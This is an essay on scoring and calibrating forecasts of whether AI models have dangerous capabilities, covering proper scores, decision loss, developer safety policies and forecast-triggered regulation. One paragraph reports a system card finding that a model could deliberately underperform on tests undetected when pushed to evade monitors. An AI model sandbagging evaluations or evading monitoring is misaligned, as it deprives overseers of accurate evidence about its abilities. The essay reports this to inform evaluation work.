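Whether one forecast can serve everybody depends on calibration. Suppose exactly one in ten of the models given a 10% chance of being dangerous is dangerous. A developer with a cut-off below 10% holds them all back. Over the whole group, this results in a smaller total loss than releasing them, because the frequency she used in her calculation is the true one. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast value and cut-off.

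Economists and computer scientists express this in terms of swap regret, which is how much a decision maker could have gained by consistently replacing each action she took with another. Suppose a developer has perfectly calibrated forecasts and treats them as true probabilities when deciding which models to release. She would not have done better by holding back every model she released, however she weighs the harm of releasing a dangerous model against the benefits lost by holding back a safe one.

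The converse also holds under a stricter version of swap regret. If 10% of the models forecast at 4% prove dangerous, a developer with any cut-off between 4% and 10% released models she should have held back. To see this in her record, she may need to look at the 4% forecasts separately from the others that led to a release. Foster and Hart's stricter version therefore allows a different replacement decision for each forecast value. Under that version, forecasts are calibrated exactly when no decision maker has any regret.

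Foster and Hart also show that approximately calibrated forecasts give an approximate version of this guarantee. A user's regret equals the calibration error measured with the proper score that matches her decision problem. That error is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary, squared-error calibration error. So if a procedure's ordinary calibration error approaches zero, the regret of every user with bounded losses does too.

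Recalibrating a forecaster means replacing each of her forecasts with how often the event occurs when she gives that forecast. A's 2% stays at 2% and her 4% becomes 10%. At 19 to 1, the developer now releases the safer fifty and holds back the rest, for a loss of 64. At 4 to 1, it releases everything, for a loss of 24. After recalibration, A's loss equals B's at 19 to 1 and is lower than B's at 4 to 1.

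The same treatment turns B's 4% and 30% into 2% and 10%, which makes the two sets of forecasts identical. Both forecasters had sorted the models into the same two groups and differed only in the probabilities they assigned. B's advantage at 19 to 1 therefore came from probabilities that happened to suit one cut-off, not from knowing more about the models. I think this is the best argument for the proper-scoring view.

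The Brier score separates these two things. As Foster and Hart recall, it is the sum of a calibration term, which measures how far the forecasts are from the frequencies, and a refinement term, which is lower when the forecaster sorts cases into more distinct groups. With the true chances standing in for frequencies, the example gives:

| Forecaster | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | Loss at 19 to 1 | Loss at 4 to 1 |
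| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.0018 | 0.0548 | 0.0566 | 114 | 24 |
| B | 0.0202 | 0.0548 | 0.0750 | 64 | 49 |
| A or B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.0548 | 0.0548 | 64 | 24 |
| 6% for every model | 0 | 0.0564 | 0.0564 | 94 | 24 |

In practice, a developer has to estimate the frequencies from known outcomes. With 100 outcomes, there is about an 18% chance that at least one group's observed frequency falls on the wrong side of 5%. Foster and Hart study a simple method for recalibrating forecasts as outcomes arrive. Whenever A says 4%, the method replaces her forecast with the share of her earlier 4% models that proved dangerous. Foster and Hart prove that, for smooth proper scores, this soon does about as well as someone who knew the final frequencies from the start.

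The guarantee doesn't extend to decision loss. Suppose the cut-off is 50%, A gives every model the same forecast, and the outcomes alternate between harmless and dangerous. The running share of dangerous outcomes is then on the wrong side of the cut-off every time, so every decision is wrong. A developer who always took the same action would be wrong only half the time. Real outcomes are unlikely to alternate this regularly, but the example shows that a hard cut-off can break a guarantee that holds for smoother scores.

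The last forecaster in the table says 6% for every model. Like the flat forecaster in the first example, she is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one model from another. Nobody who relies on her has any swap regret, yet at 19 to 1 the developer loses 94, which is 30 more than with A or B recalibrated. Swap regret doesn't measure this extra loss because it compares the developer only with others who had the same forecasts. A strictly proper score does reward the better forecaster, but the two Brier scores differ by only 0.0016, a gap that noise could easily hide in 100 outcomes.

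In a 2024 post on the blog *Statistical Modeling*, Jessica Hullman raises two further problems. The first is that the guarantee assumes the decision maker knows nothing relevant beyond the forecast. A doctor who has talked to the patient usually knows more, and so would a release committee that has read the test transcripts. The second is that calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so it can't show that any particular decision was sound. A forecaster can even achieve calibration by adding noise to her predictions, without understanding the events.

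Foster and Hart offer a partial answer to the first problem. If forecasts are calibrated for every combination of forecast and outside signal, a user loses nothing by ignoring the signal. A release committee would check, for example, that 4% of the models given a 4% forecast are dangerous, both among those a biologist was worried about and among those she wasn't. Each check like this splits the record into smaller groups.

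### The worst case over all users

No forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much the remaining error could harm their decisions. The most common measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happens. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) shows that this measure can overstate the harm. In its example, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40% and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%. The average gap is 20 percentage points, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% makes the same choices they would make with calibrated forecasts.

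Hu and Wu propose Calibration Decision Loss instead. It measures the largest gain a user could have made by recalibrating the forecasts, across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and it lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. Hu and Wu also give a forecasting algorithm whose Calibration Decision Loss shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T forecasts, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. No algorithm can guarantee that rate for expected calibration error.

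They also show that the worst case is at most twice the loss from miscalibration at the worst single cut-off. A's worst cut-off is just above 4%, where miscalibration adds an average loss of 0.03 per model (with losses of c and 1 − c). B's is just below 30%, where miscalibration adds 0.10. A's Calibration Decision Loss is therefore between 0.03 and 0.06, and B's is between 0.10 and 0.20. Someone publishing forecasts for unknown users should prefer A, even though a developer with a cut-off of 5% should prefer B.

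U-calibration is a weaker requirement. Kleinberg, Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, require only that no user would have done better with the best constant forecast, which is the overall frequency. Hu and Wu show how much weaker this is with a forecaster who says 25% before events that never happen and 75% before events that always happen. She is badly calibrated, but her U-calibration error is zero because no user would do better with a constant 50%.

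Even so, neither A nor B passes this test. A constant forecast of 6% beats A at 19 to 1 and B at 4 to 1.

For yes-or-no events, Kleinberg and colleagues can check every bounded proper score because each can be built from scores with a single cut-off, as in the derivation above. They prove that with four or more possible outcomes, no family of scores described by a finite number of parameters can generate all the bounded proper scores. The link between proper scores and cut-offs would therefore not hold for a developer that forecasts which of four or more capability tiers a model belongs to.

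A forecast designed for all users may also serve some of them less well than they could serve themselves. Existing U-calibration algorithms limit every user's total regret to roughly √T over T forecasts. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out that some users could achieve less regret by running their own learning algorithm. It examines whether one published forecast could give each user the best rate she could achieve on her own.

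### Checking calibration on a finite record

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that a measure of calibration should be actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees good decisions, and testable, meaning that people can estimate it from a finite sample and so check whether the guarantee applies. Expected calibration error is actionable but often not testable, whereas the distance from calibration, which is how far the forecasts are from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones, is testable but not actionable.

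Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, illustrate the second failure with a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days when it never rains and 49.99% on days when it always does. Her forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a constant 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated. But anyone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day. Adding random noise to the forecasts reduces the loss from such decisions. If the distance from calibration is ε, the decision loss after adding noise is at most proportional to √ε, and no repair of this kind can guarantee a better rate.

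Calibration Decision Loss fails the other requirement, testability. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. In any sample, every forecast is different and has only one outcome. With hindsight, a user could have replaced each forecast with its outcome, so even a very large sample shows a Calibration Decision Loss of at least 1/9. They conclude that no measure can be testable in their sense and also protect every user who acts on the exact forecast.

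Researchers have since relaxed one requirement or the other:

- Rossellini and colleagues compare forecasts and outcomes over whole intervals of forecasts. Their Cutoff Calibration Error is testable, but its full guarantee covers only replacements that preserve the order of the forecasts.
- *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) allows other restricted families of replacements. The more complex the family (as measured by its VC dimension, a standard gauge of how many patterns a set of rules can fit), the harder the loss is to estimate.
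- Bairaktari and colleagues allow every replacement but ask users to round each forecast to a grid before acting on it. The estimation error of their measure then falls at close to 1/√T, nearly the best possible rate.
- *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes rankECE, which it shows to be both testable and actionable.

The restriction in the first of these matters less for releases than for most problems. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a result by Roth and Shi that a user's swap regret is at most proportional to the number of available actions times the Cutoff Calibration Error, and a developer choosing whether to release, restrict or hold back a model has only three actions. The sample size is a bigger obstacle, since with 100 known outcomes 1/√T is 0.1, twice the 5% cut-off.

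### Evaluation in practice, and an objection from medicine

Most machine-learning researchers don't use proper scores to evaluate their finished models. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15% of the papers on yes-or-no classification, and in fewer than 5% at ICML.

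At ICML and FAccT, more than half of these papers reported accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. This is the zero-one score again, which suits only people who think both errors are equally bad. The health papers favoured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so A and B would tie with each other and with a forecaster who gave the two groups 50% and 99%.

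Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a measure by asking whether a fixed quota makes the decisions depend on each other and whether the cut-off is known. A developer usually judges each model separately, so their advice would be to use the Brier or logarithmic score if it is unsure of its cut-off. If it knows the cut-off exactly, they recommend net benefit, which is decision loss in another form. Their case for proper scores therefore weakens as the developer becomes more certain of its cut-off.

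Net benefit comes from decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006. At a cut-off of c, it is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus c/(1 − c) times the share that are false positives. A decision curve plots net benefit against the cut-off. In the example of 100 models, B's net benefit at a cut-off of 5% is 5/100 − (45/100)(1/19), or about 0.026. Holding back every model gives 0.011, and A gives zero because she never leads the developer to hold anything back. At a cut-off of 20%, B's net benefit is −0.063, so the developer would do better to ignore her and release everything.

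Assel and colleagues used this method in 2017 to argue that the Brier score doesn't measure clinical usefulness, because it averages over cut-offs that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues reproduced the 2017 simulation of eight tests and strategies, and the results support the argument. A highly sensitive test had the highest net benefit at a cut-off of 5% but the second-worst Brier score. The test with the best Brier score, a highly specific one, ranked sixth on net benefit.

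They keep the averaging but limit it to plausible cut-offs. For a range of 5% to 20%, this means moving every forecast outside the range to the nearer end of the range, computing the Brier score, and subtracting the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same treatment. On this measure the sensitive test ranks first, and the order matches the ranking by net benefit at 5%, except that treating everyone drops a place because it has no net benefit at a cut-off of 20%.

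They also tried this on real data about breast cancer, where guidelines differ on whether a woman should take the preventive drug tamoxifen at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They trained one model with an internal threshold of 2% and compared it with three others. The first model's ordinary Brier score was much worse (0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others), but it had the best score over the range from 1.66% to 3%.

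The limited score is proper but not strictly proper. With a range of 5% to 20%, forecasts of 30% and 60% get the same score, so a user with a cut-off of 40% can't rely on it.

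## The view that the two should be combined

A score limited to cut-offs between 5% and 20% leaves out errors that matter only outside that range. Supporters of a combined score want a strictly proper score that gives some weight to every cut-off and extra weight to those around the developer's own.

### Why a share of a strictly proper score is enough

Decision loss is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to reports that lead to the same action. A score of (1 − w) times the Brier score plus w times the decision loss is strictly proper whenever w is below 1, because any report other than the truth does worse on the Brier score and no better on the decision loss. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) proves this for any strictly proper score combined with any proper one.

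The proof doesn't establish how much worse a dishonest report scores. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the cut-off is 5%. Reporting 90% instead of 10% leaves the decision loss unchanged and adds 0.64 to the expected Brier score. The combined penalty is 0.32 when the weight on the decision loss is w = 0.5, but only 0.0064 when w = 0.99. At the higher weight, an evaluator who has some other reason to say 90% has very little incentive to be honest.

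The weight w also depends on the units of decision loss. In the example of 100 models, with true chances of 2% and 10%, the Brier score favours forecaster A (who says 2% and 4%), while decision loss at a 5% cut-off favours forecaster B (who says 4% and 30%). With costs of 1 and 19, B leads when w is above 3.5%. Dividing both costs by ten leaves the cut-off unchanged and puts decision loss on the same scale as the Brier score, but B then leads only when w is above 27%. A forecaster who gives the true chances beats A at every weight and B at every weight below 1.

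### Wind farms and frost

Raeth and Ludwig tested a combined loss on forecasts of quantities such as wind speed. Their models produce samples of possible values, which Raeth and Ludwig grade with the energy score. This score is the average distance between the samples and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. For a yes-or-no event, the energy score equals the Brier score.

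The training loss is (1 − w) times the energy score plus w times the decision loss, with the two rescaled to a similar size. At each step, the forecasting model draws ten samples, and the software finds the action with the lowest average cost across them. The decision loss is the cost of that action given what happened.

The first test used artificial data in which outcomes clustered around 0 or 2.5. The higher cluster was costly, and its probability varied with the input. A decision maker had to choose how much protection to buy. When trained on 1,600 examples with the energy score alone, the model gave the costly cluster too little probability and missed many of the changes in the best level of protection. As w rose to 0.95, the average probability the model gave the costly cluster approached the true average of 40%, though for some inputs its estimate was too high.

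At w = 1, where the energy score has no weight, the chosen actions were still good, but the forecasts collapsed to extreme values that had little to do with the data. The theory predicts this failure. The benefit of adding decision loss also shrank with more data, and at 12,800 examples the improvement in decision loss had disappeared.

The second test concerned an offshore wind farm in the Norwegian North Sea. Its operator promises an amount of power six hours ahead and pays a penalty that grows with the square of any shortfall. Above about 22 metres per second the turbines shut down for safety and output drops to zero, so an unexpected storm costs the operator most. Raeth and Ludwig used weather data from 2005 to 2019 for training and from 2021 for testing. The test data included 105 cases at or near shutdown speed.

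Decision loss averaged over all conditions barely changed with w, but forecasts improved in storms. With the middle of three penalty sizes and w = 0.9, one type of forecasting model (a diffusion model) improved its energy score in storms by 12% and its decision loss by 11%. Forecasts got slightly worse in the strong but safe winds where turbines run at full power. A second type of model already forecast storms well and improved consistently only with the largest penalty.

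The third test used next-day winter temperature forecasts for frost protection in Berlin. Frost occurred in about a quarter of the observations, so it already had plenty of influence on the energy score. Adding decision loss made the energy score worse and barely changed the cost of decisions. Above w = 0.5, some forecasts clustered around the freezing point. The diffusion model initially predicted temperatures that were too low on frosty days, and the combined loss didn't fix this. Raeth and Ludwig say they have no complete explanation.

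They also report that forecasts became better at predicting the cost of the resulting decisions, by 22% in the storms and about 15% in the best frost setting. These figures deserve less weight because they average the gap between predicted and actual cost in each case, and that measure can reward understatement. Suppose a developer releases models that each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one has a cost of 19. An honest forecast predicts a cost of 0.38 per model and has an average gap of about 0.74, while a forecast of zero has an average gap of 0.38.

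A dangerous capability is more like the storm than the frost, because it is rare and missing it does serious harm. The storm results are therefore the most encouraging for a developer, but they depend on fifteen years of training data, and the savings were too small to show up in the overall average.

### Letting accuracy guide the training

A simple sum of the two losses can fail because one dominates. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients while training a model to choose websites for advertising, in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*. The prediction-loss gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as the decision-loss gradient, and the two often pointed in conflicting directions. Adding the losses with equal weight would therefore mostly train the model for predictive accuracy.

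Their method chooses the direction halfway between the two gradients, regardless of their sizes. In a second version, the influence of the prediction gradient fades as training goes on. On a harder version of the advertising problem, regret (on a scale from 0 for the best decisions to 1 for the worst) was 0.58 after training for accuracy and 0.39 after training on decision loss. It was 0.34 for the best of five fixed mixes and 0.28 for the new method, though the reported errors are large enough that the difference between these two could be noise. On one of the other problems, a fixed mix did slightly better than the new method.

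This approach uses accuracy to help with training. Jeon and colleagues judge the result only by the decisions it leads to, and their method doesn't ensure that someone with a different cut-off could use the forecasts.

### Weighted scoring rules

Weather forecasters have another way to emphasise the cases that matter. Their standard score for a quantity is the continuous ranked probability score. For every possible value z, it compares the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z with 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. It then adds up the squared gaps. A threshold-weighted version multiplies each squared gap by a weight, which might be larger for high wind speeds. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) note in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* that the weighted score is strictly proper if the weight is positive everywhere.

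Giving some outcomes extra weight in a score usually makes forecasts of other outcomes worse. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) found that training on a weighted score improved forecasts of extreme winds and worsened forecasts of ordinary ones. Training on a mix of the plain and weighted scores reduced the problem, as did averaging the forecasts of two models trained separately. A follow-up, *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025), tunes the weights to manage the trade-off.

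These weights apply to outcomes, which limits their use for release decisions. A model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it, so there is only one dividing line between outcomes, and weighting it just multiplies the Brier score by a constant. A developer has to put the extra weight on cut-off probabilities instead. The developer could still use the weather version to score forecasts of a quantity, such as a future model's score on a hacking test.

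Raeth and Ludwig object that a fixed weight can't adjust to the decision, because forecasts of light and strong wind need precision in different places. The objection matters less for release decisions if every model has the same cut-off, but more if a miss would be far worse for some models than for others.

Shahroudi and colleagues learn the weights from data. They train a small neural network to adjust a proper score so that it predicts the profit or loss from each decision, allowing only adjustments that keep the score proper. They tested this on a seafood distributor that decides each month how much tuna to buy. On new data, the correlation between ranking forecasts by the plain score and ranking them by profit was only 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings. With learned weights, it rose to 0.73.

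The distributor sees its profit every month, but a developer rarely learns what losses a release decision caused. Shahroudi and colleagues suggest that experts set the weights when a decision's results are only partly observable.

Weighting past cases needs less computation. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*, first train an ordinary forecasting model and then give more weight to the cases where its errors led to bad decisions. But these weights depend on how each case turned out, so the best forecast under the weighted loss is generally no longer the true average, a problem that weighting cut-offs avoids.

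### Calibration for the decisions people face

A developer can also leave the training loss unchanged and correct the finished forecasts. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define decision calibration for a chosen group of decision makers. Forecasts are decision-calibrated if each member of the group can use them to correctly calculate the average loss from acting on them, whether the member follows their own decision rule or another member's.

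Forecaster A fails this test badly. A developer with a 5% cut-off who trusts A releases all 100 models and expects three misses, for a loss of 57. The true expected loss is 114. With B, the developer would expect a loss of 73, while the true expected loss is 64. With forecasts of 2% and 10%, the developer would correctly expect a loss of 64.

Decision calibration also guarantees that nobody in the group would do better, on average, by following another member's decision rule. If the group includes every possible decision maker, the requirement becomes full calibration. When forecasts cover many possible outcomes, full calibration can need an impractical amount of data. Zhao and colleagues' main result is that decision calibration needs far less if each decision maker has only a limited number of actions. In tests on skin-lesion images and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,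 their correction led to better decisions than existing methods.

*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the computation can still be hard with many outcomes. This could affect a forecast that covers many capability tiers, but not a yes-or-no forecast.

Threshold calibration applies the same idea to forecasts of a quantity. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, consider a hospital that schedules a new patient when a current patient is likely to leave within a few days. The usual test checks whether outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% mark a tenth of the time, below its 50% mark half the time, and so on. Forecasts can pass this test if errors for short-stay patients cancel errors for long-stay patients. The hospital makes different scheduling decisions for the two groups, so it can still misjudge its losses.

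Threshold calibration requires forecasts to pass the test separately on each side of every decision rule of this kind. Sahoo and colleagues prove that forecasts correctly predict the average loss for every such rule, whatever losses are assigned to the two kinds of error, if and only if they meet this requirement. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the rule with the largest error, uses it to split the cases into two groups and recalibrates each group.

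One test of threshold calibration used length-of-stay forecasts from hospital records and simulated decision makers with 50 time limits and 50 cost ratios. Threshold calibration reduced the gap between predicted and true loss more than the other methods compared, but the decisions were about as good as before. A stricter method, which tries to make every distinct forecast correct, widened the gap and made decisions worse when the forecasts came from a more flexible family.

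So this kind of calibration lets a decision maker predict the losses from her decisions, but it doesn't necessarily improve those decisions. Sahoo and colleagues point out that a forecaster who forecasts the overall distribution of outcomes for every case is threshold-calibrated. A developer relying on the forecaster who says 6% for every model would likewise predict its loss correctly but lose more than it would with better forecasts.

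### Building the costs into the probability

Yang and Bi (2025), in *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, go further and adjust the reported probability itself to reflect how harmful each kind of error is. They assume that understating a risk is worse than overstating it by the same amount, for example five times worse in cancer screening. Their main method, MetaCal, trains 100 versions of a forecasting model on random resamples of the data and sorts their probabilities for each case from lowest to highest. If understating is five times worse, it picks the 84th. A final model then learns to predict the chosen values.

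In Yang and Bi's tests with decision trees on five public data sets, MetaCal reduced the cost of miscalibration by 20% to 30% compared with no recalibration. A standard method that ignores costs increased the cost of miscalibration on all five. With random forests, MetaCal reduced the cost on four of the data sets but roughly doubled it on the fifth, which concerned credit-card defaults.

Using such a number to decide on a release would be dangerous, because the developer could count the greater harm of a miss twice. At a ratio of 19, MetaCal picks the 95th of the 100 probabilities. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0% and 8%. Their average is 4%, so releasing has an expected loss of 0.76, against 0.96 for holding back. But MetaCal would report about 7.6%, and a developer who compared that with a 5% cut-off would hold the model back. The cut-off already reflects that a miss is 19 times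 as bad as holding back a safe model. A developer may want extra caution when its estimates are uncertain, but it should add that caution openly, because a reader who sees only "7.6%" can't tell that the figure includes it.

### A combined score for releases

A better design leaves the probability unchanged and adjusts only how much each error counts. Most of this design comes from Flores and colleagues, who limit their score to plausible cut-offs. For example, a developer could put half the weight on cut-offs from 1% to 20%, compared with 19% under the Brier score. This range covers people who think a miss is between 4 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Spreading the other half evenly over the remaining cut-offs makes the score strictly proper.

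The table shows how much worse A and B score, on average, than someone who reports the true chances.

| Score | A | B | Better forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.0018 | 0.0202 | A |
| Half the weight on cut-offs from 1% to 20% | 0.0047 | 0.0229 | A |
| Half the weight on cut-offs from 4% to 6% | 0.0254 | 0.0103 | B |
| Half Brier score, half decision loss at 5% | 0.0259 | 0.0101 | B |

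A still scores better over the wide range, because B leads to worse decisions at cut-offs between 10% and 20%, but B scores better over the narrow range. Whoever sets the range can therefore decide which flawed forecaster scores better, though neither can beat an honest and accurate forecaster over any range.

Raeth and Ludwig treat the weight as a matter of preference. They suggest trying a few values, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and choosing the one that improves decisions most without reducing accuracy too much. That works for a wind farm, whose operator pays for its own mistakes. A developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, but other people bear much of the harm from a miss, so the developer has a reason to prefer a range that treats misses as less serious. A regulator, or another body that answers to those people, should set the range before anyone sees the forecasts.

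Calibration doesn't remove the need for such a score. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) study a forecaster who wants to influence the people using her forecasts. They give an algorithm that finds the decision-calibrated forecasts that suit her best.

Suppose a regulator allows the release of any model whose forecast chance of being dangerous is below 5%. A developer has 100 models and knows which fifty have a 2% chance of being dangerous and which fifty have a 10% chance. It groups 29 of the riskier models with the fifty safer ones and reports 4.9% for all 79, which is the group's average. It reports 10% for the other 21. Every forecast is calibrated, but the regulator now allows 79 models instead of 50, and its expected loss rises from 64 to 93.

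The Brier score penalises this by only about 0.001. The score with half its weight between 4% and 6% penalises it by 0.013, about eleven times as much. This is a good reason to add weight near the cut-off, since someone who wants a particular decision gains most from blurring the forecasts there.

### Does the weight hide a judgement about costs?

A combined score includes a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, and critics can object that it looks like a measure of accuracy alone. The Brier score and accuracy already include such judgments. In criminal sentencing, as Flores and colleagues point out, judging by accuracy would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Stating a range of 1% to 20% at least lets people see the judgment and dispute it.

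The objection is stronger when developers use the score for training. In theory, the weight doesn't change which forecast is best, but in practice it affects which way an imperfect forecasting model errs. With the largest shortfall penalty, one of Raeth and Ludwig's wind models began to exaggerate wind speeds near the shutdown point, which they interpret as hedging against the penalty. Someone using those forecasts to plan a ferry crossing couldn't know that the cost of missing a power contract had raised the predicted speeds.

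A developer could avoid most of this by training on a plain proper score and using the combined score only to judge the results. If it publishes its forecasts and the outcomes, anyone who dislikes the weight can rescore them with a different one. If it trains on the combined score instead, the weight affects the forecasts, and outsiders can't easily remove that effect.

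## The view that no forecast should settle a release, and what recent releases show

Outsiders can rescore a developer's forecasts only if the developer has made some. Many release decisions are instead based on a written case that the risks are acceptable, which people criticise and then accept or reject. Supporters of this approach accept probabilities as evidence but don't base the decision on a single number.

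### A strong argument instead of a cut-off

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, sets a standard of argument for each capability threshold. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. If the model could replace the rare specialists needed to design a new weapon, the argument also has to cover well-funded groups.

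Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the controls required at each capability level. Anthropic later decided these lists were too rigid for future models, and it says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

Anthropic presents its own arguments in Risk Reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. This risk-benefit determination serves the same purpose as comparing p with C/(C + L), except that p, C and L can be described in words instead of numbers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If their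 case depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

Anthropic recommends the strong-argument standard for the whole industry, but it commits outright to meeting the standard only if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development and release until it could make the argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if all those with such models can make strong arguments. To know whether the outright commitment applies, Anthropic needs to forecast how capable its own model will be and when competitors will have highly capable models.

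### What the tests can support

The first argument against relying on forecasts is that the evidence behind them is weak. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing method because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict how far below a threshold a model needed to stay. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, since such tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that ruling out a threshold had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

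Tests of present capabilities are also indirect, because nobody can responsibly ask a team to build a new biological weapon to see whether a model helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 instead describes an exercise in protecting plants from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three with relevant specialist knowledge and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a defence. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. This was the strongest sign from any of the evaluations that the model could replace rare specialists.

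Six pairs are too few to establish much. If specialists and generalists were equally good with the AI model's help, two generalist pairs would take the top two places 20% of the time. If a specialist pair still beat a generalist pair two times out of three, this would happen about 8% of the time under a simple statistical model of rankings. The result is therefore 2.4 times as likely if the AI model has erased the difference as it is if specialists keep that advantage. An evaluator who considered only these two possibilities and gave the first a 10% chance beforehand should now give it about 21%.

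That calculation is also a partial answer to the case against forecasts. When evidence is too weak and indirect for certainty, a forecaster can still express the uncertainty as a probability. A yes-or-no verdict leaves that uncertainty out and may hide a serious risk. For example, if making a weapon takes five steps and the model has an independent 80% chance of being able to help enough with each, the chance that it can help enough with all five is about 33%. The right verdict is then "probably not", but a developer with a 5% cut-off should still hold the model back.

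A test can also fail because the model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when pushed to evade its monitors. OpenAI has seen this mostly in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra otherwise violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, an evaluator has to consider that a low score may not reflect low ability.

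Ambiguous thresholds are a harder problem for forecasters. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major reason. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

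In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. An evaluator who had assumed the opposite in June would have to lower her forecast in July without having learned anything new about the models.

The ambiguity soon mattered in practice. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI itself was much of the reason. The estimate resembles the threshold in Anthropic's policy, but METR compared progress on "well specified tasks" with the previous year, while the policy compares progress in capabilities as a whole with the fastest sustained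 progress before AI contributed significantly. Readers who agreed on all the numbers could therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

Neither a proper scoring rule nor decision loss can fix an ambiguous threshold, because both can be calculated only after someone judges whether the event happened. Suppose one evaluator reads the threshold strictly and forecasts 5%, while another reads it loosely and forecasts 50%. Their scores will depend on whose reading the judge shares, and may show little about who understood the model better.

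### Letting a probability trigger regulation

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, has similar doubts about capability tests but reaches the opposite conclusion. Tests may measure the wrong capability, or detect the right one only after the dangerous change has happened, so Abaluck wants forecast probabilities of disaster to trigger regulation before anyone has demonstrated the capability.

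A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting systems built on advanced AI models, with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. If the headline figure rose above a set level, the developer would have to pause, and people would audit its work. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

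Abaluck wants the questions to be as precise as contracts on a prediction market. In one example, OpenAI gives the public general access to a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The forecast is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause. This is a harm forecast, and its wording leaves much less room for argument than a phrase like "significantly help".

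The systems would first have to forecast more common events accurately. They would need to beat public forecasts of events such as model release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They would also need to predict milestones closer to catastrophe, such as how much one model can speed up the training of another, or how well a model solves laboratory problems. On both kinds of question, they would have to beat prediction markets and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy.

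Abaluck finds that the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. Until the models catch up, superforecasters would supplement the automated forecasts. Models with inside information might do better than these comparisons suggest, but Abaluck's tests would have to establish whether they do.

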